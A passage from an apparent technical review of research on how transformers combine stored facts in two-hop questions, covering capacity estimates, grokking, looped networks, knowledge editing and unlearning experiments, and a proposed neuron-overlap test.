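| two stored functions | 2*NR* log₂ *N* | 339,000 | 169,000 |
| one reused function | *NR* log₂ *N* | 169,000 | 85,000 |

For example, suppose a model with 200,000 parameters answers all of these questions correctly. If it uses a table, it stores 14.4 bits per parameter, far more than any known transformer does. If it reuses one function, it stores only 0.85 bits per parameter, leaving more than half of its capacity unused. If it uses two functions, it stores 1.7, close to the expected limit.

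Johnston and colleagues made this comparison across many sizes of model and dataset, and adjusted for errors. Without a chain of thought, the results fitted two stored functions far better than the alternatives. With a chain of thought, the models stored more information than two functions would allow, and approached the figure for one reused function. This makes sense, because a model that has written down the mother's name can look up her boss with the same weights it uses for a direct question.

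The algorithms also make different predictions about questions that were missing from training.

| What the training included | Table of answers | Two stored functions | One reused function |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact two-hop question | correct | correct | correct |
| both facts in the same roles, but never combined | wrong | correct | correct |
| both facts, but only in direct questions | wrong | wrong | correct |

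Johnston and colleagues tested this by removing chosen elements from the two-hop questions while keeping every fact as a direct question. In one test, they removed all two-hop questions that involved "mother". Without a chain of thought, the models answered new combinations of familiar steps but failed whenever the two-hop training questions had left out part of either step, as expected if the models store two functions.

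With a chain of thought, the results fit a single reused function less neatly. The models always handled two-hop questions whose second fact they had seen only in direct questions, but never those whose first person had been left out of the two-hop training. The other tests gave mixed results. The success with second facts is the most relevant here because it suggests that writing out the bridge entity removes the need for a second copy.

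Johnston and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their capacity estimates. Their models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on direct questions, and results for deeper models were less consistent. The method also tests its assumptions about the algorithm and the capacity limit together. The tests on missing questions don't depend on that limit, so they make the conclusion more convincing.

A search for the bridge entity inside the models would have missed this. Johnston and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal states. On their measure, a probe that had learned nothing would have an error of 6.47. In the largest model, the error at the relation word in the last layer was 3.81 for the bridge entity and 3.82 for an arbitrary relation of the first person named. The probes therefore predicted Bob's mother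 hardly better than his other relations, although the model's behaviour fitted a two-step lookup. They also predicted the bridge entity no better in models that looked up two facts than in models that had memorized a table of answers.

### Facts that training never used as a second step

Knowing that a network stores every fact twice does not tell us which copy it uses to answer a direct question. If it uses the later copy, the invariance assumption can still hold for the second fact. Experiments on even simpler data give a better idea of where each lookup happens.

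In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the KN Score, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. Each fact was a short sequence of symbols for an entity, a relation and another entity. A two-hop question gave an entity followed by two relations, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse". They combined 95% of the facts into two-hop questions and presented the other 5% only as direct questions.

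The model learned its training examples within about 14,000 steps, but it then answered at most 9.2% of new combinations correctly. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of them correctly. Improvement that comes long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. But the model had still not learned to combine facts from the 5% after 2 million steps.

To find the reason, Wang and colleagues replaced the trained model's internal states with those from altered questions and checked which replacements changed the answer. Layers up to 5 looked up the first fact and represented the bridge entity at the first relation's position. Layers 5 to 8 combined it with the second relation to look up the second fact. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of every fact that could serve as a second step. Training never used the 5% of facts in that role, so the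 upper layers got no training signal to store them.

The same account explains the delay. In one version of the experiment, training included 273,600 two-hop questions. A model that memorizes every answer has to store 313,600 items, counting the 40,000 facts, while a model that keeps a second copy of facts needs at most 80,000. The training procedure penalizes large weights, and Wang and colleagues argue that it slowly favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this, models improved faster when a higher proportion of the training data was two-hop questions.

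Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also trained transformers on symbolic facts. The models first memorized, then handled new combinations of familiar steps, and then some combinations that cross the boundary between the two groups of facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses a similar division to test new first and second steps separately, again in an eight-layer model. In the table, a "new" fact is one that appeared in training only as a direct question. The last column gives results for a network that reuses its layers.

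| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Network with shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | familiar | about 100% | 100% |
| new | familiar | over 80% | 97% |
| familiar | new | near 0% | 97% |
| new | new | near 0% | 84% |

A direct question is thus enough to teach a fact for use as a first step, but not as a second step. Word order explains part of this difference. In these sequences, the first two symbols of a two-hop question are identical to a direct question about the first fact, so the model must process that fact in the same way in both cases, but it need not do so for the second fact.

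To find where the model looks up a fact in a direct question, the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the entity in three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking it in low layers damaged the answers, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For two-hop questions, they blocked attention from the second relation to the first, where the bridge entity is. This had almost no effect in low layers but caused near-total failure in layers 6 to 8. In direct questions, a simple linear formula could also predict the final state from the state at layer 5, which suggests that the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only passed it on.

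This is the clearest evidence in these experiments against the invariance assumption. The model appears to look up the second fact in lower layers for a direct question and in upper layers for a two-hop question, so different neurons must retrieve it. The researchers did not compare individual neurons, and some upper neurons may help produce the name in both cases. But a search for neurons using the direct question would probably miss those that connect the bridge entity with the answer.

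### Networks that use the same layers twice

If the lack of a later copy causes the failures, a network that can run its lower layers again should avoid these failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes such a network, in which the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the output of the first four layers passes through the same weights again. As the table shows, this looped network could use facts as a second step even if they had appeared only in direct questions.

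The accuracy figures vary within the paper. In the main results, the shared network scored 97% when the first fact was new and the second familiar, and 84% when both were new. In an appendix, those figures are 80% and 60%. The appendix figures may describe a shallower network, since adding layers improved accuracy in other tests in the paper. Either way, the ordinary network scored near zero when the second fact was new.

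The Decoder's *transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning*, a news report on the study by Wang and colleagues, describes the same remedy. Their network with shared weights also learned to combine facts that had not appeared in the two-hop training, though more slowly than facts that had.

Sharing weights also changes how the network represents the bridge entity. A neuron needs similar inputs to respond to General Motors both when a question names it and when the model infers it. The researchers compared the state of an inferred bridge entity after layer 5 with the state of the same entity after layer 1 when the text names it. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the similarity was −0.003 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one.

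In a looped network, the same neurons can therefore hold the second fact for both kinds of question. But each neuron has two activations at every position, one for each pass. A researcher who recorded only the first pass would see the neurons respond to the named company in the direct question but not to the inferred company in the two-hop question, even if the network recalled the fact in the second pass.

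The researchers also found a remedy that does not require shared weights. They took an ordinary trained network and trained its upper layers further on the neglected facts, using as input the internal states that represent the entity and relation during a two-hop question. This greatly improved accuracy on new second facts, although the extra training included no two-hop questions about them. A later copy of a fact thus seems to be enough, provided it responds to an inferred entity as well as a named one.

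### Putting facts in the right layers

Balesni and colleagues tried and failed to supply later copies in a much larger model. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They also trained it on two-hop questions about 450 of the 693 pairs, to teach it how to combine facts, and tested it on the other 243. The model learned the individual facts and could combine them with a chain of thought, but without one it did no better than chance. Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o failed in the same way.

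If the only obstacle were the order of the layers that store the two facts, placing the facts at random would give about 50% accuracy, or more if the model stored some facts several times. To impose the right order, Balesni and colleagues trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts. They then trained all layers on two-hop questions and repeated the sequence. Accuracy on the test pairs did not improve. They also tried to make the model identify the bridge entity in layer 10. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

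These results count against the simple idea that a fact only has to be in a late enough layer. But they are compatible with the small-model experiments, because the test facts never appeared as a second step in training. Layers 12 to 24 learned Hay's birthplace from questions that named her, so their neurons learned to respond to the states that her written name produces. The state may be quite different when the model infers Hay from "Russ's spouse". Balesni and colleagues suggest the same cause, that a state suited to outputting a name may be unsuitable as input for another lookup.

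An experiment by Balesni and colleagues also fits this explanation. They taught Llama 3 8B Instruct invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and asked two-hop questions that combined each with a real second fact, such as who created that language. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had combined them perfectly, it should have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. It answered roughly 20% correctly, which is well above chance.

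Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising, but it matches small models' success when the first fact is new and the second is familiar. The model's original training text may well have used the fact about who created Scala as a second step. Pairing a real first fact with an invented second fact would test this explanation. The model should fail if a fact needs training as a second step.

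The model also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Neither case requires a second copy of a fact, because the model can learn a direct association between the first entity and the answer from a shared document, and can use attention to retrieve both facts from a prompt.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The depth argument assumes that a model identifies the bridge entity before it looks up the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found exceptions in questions with more than two hops. The study used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with questions that the models answered correctly and for which they could recall every fact. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, measured at the end of the question's subject for bridge entities and at the last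 word for the final answer.

| Model | Hops | Bridge entities, in order | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60, 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37, 3.59, 8.18 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08, 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61, 5.59, 4.06 | 4.24 |

In Llama 3 8B, the answer to a four-hop question became readable before the first two bridge entities did. A model that looks up facts strictly one after another could not produce this order. Liu and colleagues propose that lower layers recall many related entities at once, including some from later steps, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. In their interventions, this early recall affected which answer the model chose.

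The two-hop results are consistent with the depth argument, since the bridge entity appears well before the answer in both models. The evidence from longer questions is weaker than it looks from the layer numbers, because each average covers only the questions for which Patchscopes found the entity, so two averages may describe different questions. GPT-J also answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes is noisy in low layers, although the four-hop result in Llama 3 remained after they applied their filters.

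A shortcut could also make the answer readable early. If the last words of a question ask for an official language, the model may guess "English" before it has identified any country, even if it has learned all the facts. Whether the early answer comes from a guess or from broad recall matters little for the invariance assumption, because in both cases the model could reach the answer without the neurons that retrieve it from the bridge entity in a direct question.

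### From small models to large ones

The case for a second copy is strongest in models with few layers and artificial training data. These models were trained on many two-hop questions for every fact, up to ten for each direct question in Johnston and colleagues' experiments. Balesni and colleagues doubt that ordinary training text contains so many. A large model is also trained on the same fact in thousands of different sentences and has far more layers, so it could store several copies without any training on two-hop questions. It may then use some of the same late neurons for direct and two-hop questions.

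Some findings do carry over. The looped network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also handled natural-language questions from Wikidata, with 79% accuracy on new second facts in one version and 74% in another. The order of steps that Biran and colleagues found in models of up to 70 billion parameters matches the order in the eight-layer networks. No experiment has yet found two copies of one fact in a large model and shown which copy each kind of question uses.

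Newer models still struggle to combine facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, which correctly answered at most 64% of two-hop questions from memory and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and 16 misleading chains, the same models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions.

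These models therefore have enough layers to perform two steps in a row, so a lack of depth alone cannot explain their errors on two-hop questions answered from memory. Attention can retrieve a fact from the prompt at any layer, whereas a fact stored in the weights is available only in certain layers and perhaps only for certain inputs. This fits the idea that many facts lack a usable copy in later layers.

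Results on longer questions suggest that depth also matters. If a model combines two known facts 64% of the time and each further step is equally likely to succeed, it should answer 0.64³, or 26%, of four-hop questions, which require three combinations. None of the models exceeded 12%. Accuracy also fell with more hops when the facts were in the prompt, to 29% for Kimi at six hops and to chance for DeepSeek and Nemotron. The models did not need copies in their weights in that case, so the number of steps they can complete in one pass must also limit them.

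## What editing or deleting a fact shows about where else it is held

If a model uses the same weights for a fact in direct questions and in reasoning, changing the fact in those weights should change every answer that depends on it. Suppose a researcher edits a model to answer "Bill Ford" when asked "Who chairs General Motors?" The model should then give the same answer when asked who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice. If it still answers "Mary Barra", the edit missed something that the multi-step answer relies on. Researchers can therefore use edits to look for second copies of facts in ordinary pretrained models.

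### What an edit changes

Most of these experiments use locate-then-edit methods, which choose the layers that seem to hold a fact and then rewrite weights there. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes one matrix *W* in one feed-forward block, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. If *a* is the list of the neurons' activations at some position, the block's output there is *Wa*. ROME records the activations *a*\* at the last token of "General Motors" in a direct question and finds an output *v*\* that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes *W* so that *a*\* produces *v*\*:

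$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v^*-Wa^*)\,(C^{-1}a^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}a^*)^\top a^*}$$

The matrix *C* summarizes the neurons' activations on ordinary text and helps to limit the effect on other inputs. For any other list of activations *a*, the edit adds only a fraction of the intended change:

$$\hat Wa-Wa=\frac{(C^{-1}a^*)^\top a}{(C^{-1}a^*)^\top a^*}\,(v^*-Wa^*)$$

The edit therefore responds to one pattern of activations in one layer. Suppose neurons A and B have activations 2 and 1 in the direct question, but 0 and 2 in the Holden question. If *C* is the identity matrix, the fraction is (2×0 + 1×2)/(2² + 1²) = 0.4, so the Holden question gets only 40% of the change, although neuron B is active in both questions. An edit in an early layer also cannot respond to a company that the model identifies only in a later layer, by the depth argument.

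Even rewording a prompt changes the model's activations for the subject. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these activations in GPT-J between original and reworded prompts. The similarity fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25, on a scale where 1 means the activations point in the same direction.

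MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once. Researchers usually apply both methods to early and middle layers.

MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues built from Wikidata in 2023, is the standard test of whether edits carry over to reasoning. Each item has a chain of two to four facts, an edit to at least one of them, direct questions about each fact, and multi-hop questions whose answer should change. In an example from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, the edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

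### Old answers that survive an edit

Ju and colleagues edited the 3,000 items they had used for their overlap measure. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they used MEND, which learns how to update the weights. They then asked the edited models each multi-hop question in three wordings. They separated items in which a direct question still got the wrong answer from those in which every direct answer was right but a multi-hop answer was wrong, and split the wrong multi-hop answers into old answers and other errors. The table gives percentages of items. The rows add up to more than 100% because an item's three wordings can have different outcomes.

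| Model | Method | New answer | A direct edit failed | Old answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEND | 23.0 | 33.0 | 19.0 | 43.8 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 8.9 | 39.9 | 14.6 | 47.9 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 9.0 | 33.4 | 19.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEND | 20.0 | 43.6 | 21.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 12.2 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 58.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 12.6 | 32.0 | 21.6 | 53.7 |

For between 24% and 37% of the items whose direct edits all succeeded, the model still gave the old answer to at least one wording of the multi-hop question. An old answer can persist only if the model could give it before the edit, and according to *Locate-then-edit*, unedited GPT-J answers only about 40% of these questions correctly. Many of the other errors are therefore probably unrelated to editing.

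Ju and colleagues attribute the old answers to shortcuts that bypass the edited fact. But the model would also give the old answer if it identified General Motors and then found its chairperson in a later, unedited copy of that fact, so the answer alone doesn't show which route the model took.

The old answer could also come from the edited weights themselves. He and colleagues found that after an edit, the original answer was still among the ten most likely next tokens in 46% of cases. They think that an edit adds a stronger signal without erasing the old one. If a two-hop question activates the added signal only weakly, the model can give the old answer again.

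Ju and colleagues found that old answers persisted more often when the question's subject and answer frequently occur together in Wikipedia, which they take as evidence for shortcuts. The finding fits that explanation, but well-known entities also appear in more varied text, which gives a model more chances to learn a second copy of facts about them.

They also tried to remove the shortcuts. For pairs that occur together more than ten times, they ran the knowledge neuron search on the multi-hop question and zeroed the neurons that it found for all three wordings.

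| Model | Method | Old answer, before → after erasure | New answer, before → after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEND | 25.8% → 25.4% | 29.2% → 29.6% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 18.8% → 17.5% | 13.7% → 15.8% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 25.9% → 22.1% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEND | 31.1% → 21.5% | 25.0% → 23.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 32.1% → 25.4% | 17.7% → 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 29.3% → 22.1% | 17.5% → 20.1% |

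If a shortcut had been overriding a working two-step route, erasing the shortcut should have made the model give the new answer more often. In Llama 2, old answers became much rarer, but new answers increased by at most 2.7 percentage points. The search had selected neurons that promote the old answer, so zeroing them would suppress that answer whether it came from a shortcut or from a later copy of the old fact.

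### Editing the first fact or the second

Comparing edits to different facts in the chain can help distinguish a shortcut from an unedited copy of a fact in later layers. A shortcut uses neither fact, so it should preserve the old answer whichever one a researcher edits. An unedited later copy should preserve the old answer mainly when the edited fact is the second step.

*Locate-then-edit* compares the effects of editing the first and second facts in two-hop questions. It uses GPT-J and PMET, an editing method from the same family as ROME. After edits to the first fact, the model gave the new answer to 64% of two-hop questions. After edits to the second fact, it did so for only 3%. For prompts the model had to complete, the figures were 43% and 5%.

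The old answers in the full benchmark show the same contrast. When the edited fact was at the start of the chain, PMET reduced the share of old answers from 38% to 24%. When it was at the end, the share barely fell, from 44% to 42%. Shortcuts alone do not easily explain this difference.

The paper attributes this to layer depth. In a two-hop question, information about the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 at the last word, and information about the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Removing the bridge entity's name from feed-forward outputs in layers 17 to 21 reduced those outputs' support for the answer. Earlier work on direct questions found that models retrieve facts mainly in shallow layers, at the subject's position.

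The proposed remedy, IFMET, therefore makes two edits. The first changes shallow layers using a direct prompt, as PMET does. The second changes deeper layers using a prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". When the edited fact came last in the chain, adding the second edit raised the share of new answers from 7% to 33% and lowered the share of old answers to 24%. The table shows results on a smaller set of questions when the researchers removed or altered parts of the method.

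| Edit | Multi-hop accuracy | Direct accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| IFMET, both edits | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| deeper layers only, two-hop prompt | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| both depths, but direct prompts throughout | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| shallow layers only, both kinds of prompt | 15.1% | 99.6% |

Putting the fact in deeper layers helped much more when the researchers derived the edit from a two-hop prompt. This agrees with Balesni and colleagues' finding that a late enough position is not sufficient. But the deeper edit on its own also changed two-thirds of the direct answers, so those layers are not used only for reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from the two-hop prompts resembling the test questions, since they were built from the benchmark's own facts.

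### The same edit in six layers

He and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, which they call redundant editing. They ran ROME separately on several layers of GPT-J, then combined all the edited layers in one model. The table gives accuracy on two-hop questions after an edit to either the first or the second fact. Direct accuracy is measured on reworded questions about an edited second fact. Specificity is measured on CounterFact, a benchmark of edits to single facts. It is the share of similar subjects for which the model still prefers the true answer to the edited one.

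| Edited layers | Two-hop, first fact edited | Two-hop, second fact edited | Direct, second fact edited | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 72.1% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 28.1% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 88.9% | 38.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 91.6% | 17.0% |

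A single edit works best in early layers for the first fact and in late layers for the second, as the depth argument predicts. The advantage of late layers is larger than two-hop accuracy alone suggests, because late edits often fail even on reworded direct questions. For the second fact, the ratio of two-hop accuracy to direct accuracy rises from 5% in layer 5 to 36% in layer 20.

Six edits raised average two-hop accuracy to 31.6%, from 16.1% with the best single edit. The whole gain came from edits to the second fact. Accuracy after edits to the first fact fell by five percentage points.

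The collapse in specificity may explain this gain. When researchers edit the second fact, the edited answer is also the correct two-hop answer. If an edit makes the Burj Khalifa's country Spain, "Spain" is also the right answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?". A model that tends to answer "Spain" to any question about a building's country will get this right without identifying the Burj Khalifa. After an edit to the first fact, by contrast, repeating the edited answer is an error, and He and colleagues found that six edits made this error more common. Of the questions the model would have answered correctly if it could not give the edited answer, it gave the edited answer to 56% after six edits, 30% after one edit in layer 5, and 3% without editing.

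The model's text also became much more repetitive, with the benchmark's measure of variety falling from 621 to 290. Accuracy on the unedited first fact fell from 75% to 50% when the second fact had six edits. The single-layer results are therefore better evidence for the depth argument than the larger gain from six layers.

### Training a model to use the new fact

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *CaKE* that whether an edit works better for the first or second fact in a chain of reasoning depends on where the method edits the model. ROME, which changes an early layer, did better when the edited fact was the first step, while WISE, which adds new weights in a late layer, did better when it was the second. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain this, because second facts would have to be harder for ROME and first facts harder for WISE.

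Their own method, Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing (CaKE), trains small additional matrices in every layer instead of selecting one layer. The training tasks require the new fact. If the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, one task describes three people in different coloured clothes, and the model must give the citizenship of "the person in green". Another lists the page of a book on which each country appears, and the model must give the page with that person's country.

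| Llama 3 8B Instruct on MQuAKE | Individual steps correct | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| before editing | 79.0% | 27.0% |
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| training on plain statements of the fact | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| IFMET, as reimplemented for the comparison | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% |

ROME and CaKE achieve similar accuracy on individual steps but differ by 40 percentage points on multi-hop questions. So success on direct questions after an edit is very little evidence that the model can use the new fact in reasoning. But CaKE also doubles the model's multi-hop accuracy from before editing, which was presumably measured on the original facts. Its training tasks must therefore improve how the model combines facts in general, and may create new routes for doing so. This makes the result only weak evidence that the model already held a second copy of the fact that needed updating.

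Model size may also matter. In Llama 3 70B Instruct, training on plain statements gave 53% accuracy on multi-hop questions, close to CaKE's 65%. The comparison at that size did not include ROME or MEMIT, so it is unclear whether edits to one or a few layers also fail in larger models.

### Deleting a fact

Unlearning methods try to make a model lose particular facts without retraining it from scratch. If all uses of a fact depend on the same weights, deleting it should also disrupt multi-hop questions that need it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Breaking Chains*, using facts from MQuAKE. One of their methods, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. On its own, it also ruined the models' other knowledge, so they combined it with training on facts the models should keep. The table shows how often the correct answer ranked first.

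| Model | Question | Needs a deleted fact, before → after | Needs only retained facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | direct | 99.2% → 66.8% | 98.9% → 92.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | multi-hop | 98.1% → 88.3% | 98.3% → 93.0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini Instruct | direct | 89.1% → 34.9% | 87.7% → 65.8% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini Instruct | multi-hop | 81.4% → 80.9% | 81.5% → 85.3% |

In Llama, deletion lowered the score on direct questions about the deleted facts by 26 percentage points more than it lowered the score on questions about retained facts. For multi-hop questions, the extra drop was only 4.5 points. In Phi, deletion removed most of the direct answers but hardly changed the multi-hop score.

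The ranking score seems very lenient, however. Unmodified Llama gets 98% on multi-hop questions by that score, but its written answers score only 29 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. On this stricter measure, Phi's score fell from 53 to 27 on multi-hop questions that needed a deleted fact. It fell almost as far, from 54 to 31, on those that needed only retained facts, so most of the first drop was general damage.

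A larger comparison found less consistent results. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, applied six methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the models lost 44% of their original accuracy on direct questions and 43% on questions that chain facts together. The loss was larger on direct questions in ten of the 18 combinations of method and model, and larger on chained questions in the other eight.

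How much forgetting affects chained questions seems to depend on the method. Task Vector, which subtracts a learned difference from the model's weights, affected chained questions more than direct ones in all three models. Two other methods affected chained questions less than direct ones in every model. One suppresses attention to important words in the text to forget, and the other intervenes on the first tokens of that text. Both act on how the fact appears in particular text, so they might not affect a chained question even if it uses the same weights. Task Vector could affect chained questions more because it removes the fact more thoroughly, or because it does more damage to multi-step answering in general. The main results cannot distinguish these explanations because they include no chained questions about retained facts.

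### Editing as evidence of location

Several of these studies infer from a successful edit that the edited layers hold the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They located each fact with Causal Tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's name, restores the original internal states in a few layers, and measures how far the correct answer recovers. They then used ROME to edit the same fact in different layers and compared the results.

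Hase and colleagues found that how strongly tracing located a fact in a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible improvement in every layer they tried except the last. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods, but did not find a strong relationship. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

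*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by searching for the best possible edit at each location. In their example, edits at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues) suggests a possible mechanism. It found that ROME adds the new information mainly at the edited layer, and that later attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt. An edit can therefore supply an answer from a layer that never held the original fact.

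This weakens the case from IFMET. Its success in editing deeper layers shows that weights there can control two-hop answers, but not that they held the old fact. The failures of shallow edits are more informative. If an edit changes the direct answer but the model still answers the two-hop question using the old fact, the two-hop answer cannot depend entirely on the output that the edit changed. It could still depend on some of the same neurons, because a rank-one edit has little effect when those neurons are active in a different combination.

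Hase and colleagues also used only direct prompts, and they compared whole layers in GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL. They did not test whether tracing a fact during a two-hop question predicts which edits change the two-hop answer.

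## A test that could confirm or refute the assumption

Editing experiments change a model's weights and then check its answers, so they show only indirectly which neurons the original model used. A more direct test would be to find a fact's neurons separately for direct and two-hop questions, compare the two sets, and then measure how removing each set affects both kinds of question. No published study appears to have done all of this for the same facts. Ju and colleagues compared the two sets in GPT-J but did not measure how much each kind of question depends on each set. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao and colleagues found that models answering multi-hop questions reuse much of the single-hop circuit (the components that matter for an answer), especially certain attention heads. But two questions can share an attention head, or a whole feed-forward block, without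 sharing the neurons that carry a fact.

### Choosing the questions

The test needs two-hop questions that the model answers correctly without a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of such questions, called SOCRATES, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They started with about 100,000 items from Wikidata and removed every item whose first entity and answer, under any of their names, appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. About 32,000 items remained, and they reduced these to 7,232, partly by removing some items of the most common type.

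They also removed questions that a model could get right by coincidence. Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics, so a model asked for the host country in her birth year could answer correctly by naming her own country. They also excluded questions in which a language model could guess the bridge entity from a name, as with the country of the University of Washington.

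These filters make a large difference. In an older dataset, the subject and answer appeared together in a single public training corpus for 85% of the questions. When Yang and colleagues built a comparison dataset without their precautions, models seemed to combine facts about three times as often.

A model can also guess the answer from the rest of a question. Yang and colleagues therefore ask each question again with the first entity replaced by "the person", and again with the whole description of the bridge entity removed. If the model still gives the right answer, they drop the item. Another check is to delete the first relation, which is like asking "Who is the chairperson of the Holden Caprice?" When Yao and colleagues did this to some prompts, GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still answer. A model that still answers may have understood that the question means the car's manufacturer, but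 dropping such items is safer.

Few items may be left for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, among the strongest models of 2024, answered only 434 and 438 SOCRATES questions correctly, about 8% of the usable ones whose facts they knew. They succeeded on more than 80% when the bridge entity was a country but on only 6% or 7% when it was a year, and the dataset has 6,975 items with a year as the bridge and only 166 with a country. For OLMo 7B, which is close in size to the models in most neuron studies, Yang and colleagues found 110 suitable items whose facts the model knew at some point in its training. It answered only 13 of the two-hop questions correctly at any point.

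Researchers could find more items by applying the same filters to TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 items from Yang and colleagues' earlier study. *ImplicitHop* uses a rule that takes less work. It drops a chain if Wikidata directly links two entities that are not adjacent in the chain, or if an entity's name is part of an earlier entity's name. But two entities without a link in Wikidata may still appear together in many texts, so this rule can't replace the search through documents.

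Questions about countries may also be an unusually favourable case. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on them because training texts often combine facts about countries. If so, models have had more opportunity to learn to use these facts in a second reasoning step, and the results may not hold for other kinds of facts.

### Searching each question separately

For each item, a researcher would run the neuron search on several wordings of each direct question and of the two-hop question. Adding another two-hop question that ends in the same fact, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Cadillac Escalade?", would also help. The search should keep the same number of neurons for every wording, for example the 25 with the highest scores, so that differences in set size don't distort the overlap. The amount of computation is manageable. *Unveiling Factual Recall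 Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (Wang et al.) reports 96 GPU hours per model for all of its searches, which covered far more facts than this test needs.

The search should record each neuron's layer and token position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* treats the same neuron at two positions as two separate parts of a circuit. This is useful for tracing a computation, but both parts use the same weights. If a neuron matters at "Motors" in the direct question and at the last word of the Holden question, the fact may be stored in the same place even though the model retrieves it at a different point in the text. A researcher should therefore count the overlap twice, once for neurons at any position and once for neurons at corresponding positions. The natural positions to compare are the two that Biran and colleagues examined, here "Caprice"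 and the last word of the prompt. Recording layers helps identify a second copy of the fact, which must lie above the layer where the model identifies General Motors.

The first fact needs a different comparison because its direct question and the multi-step question have different answers, so the two searches select neurons that promote different names. Low overlap between the neurons selected at the end of the two questions would therefore not show that the model identified the manufacturer differently.

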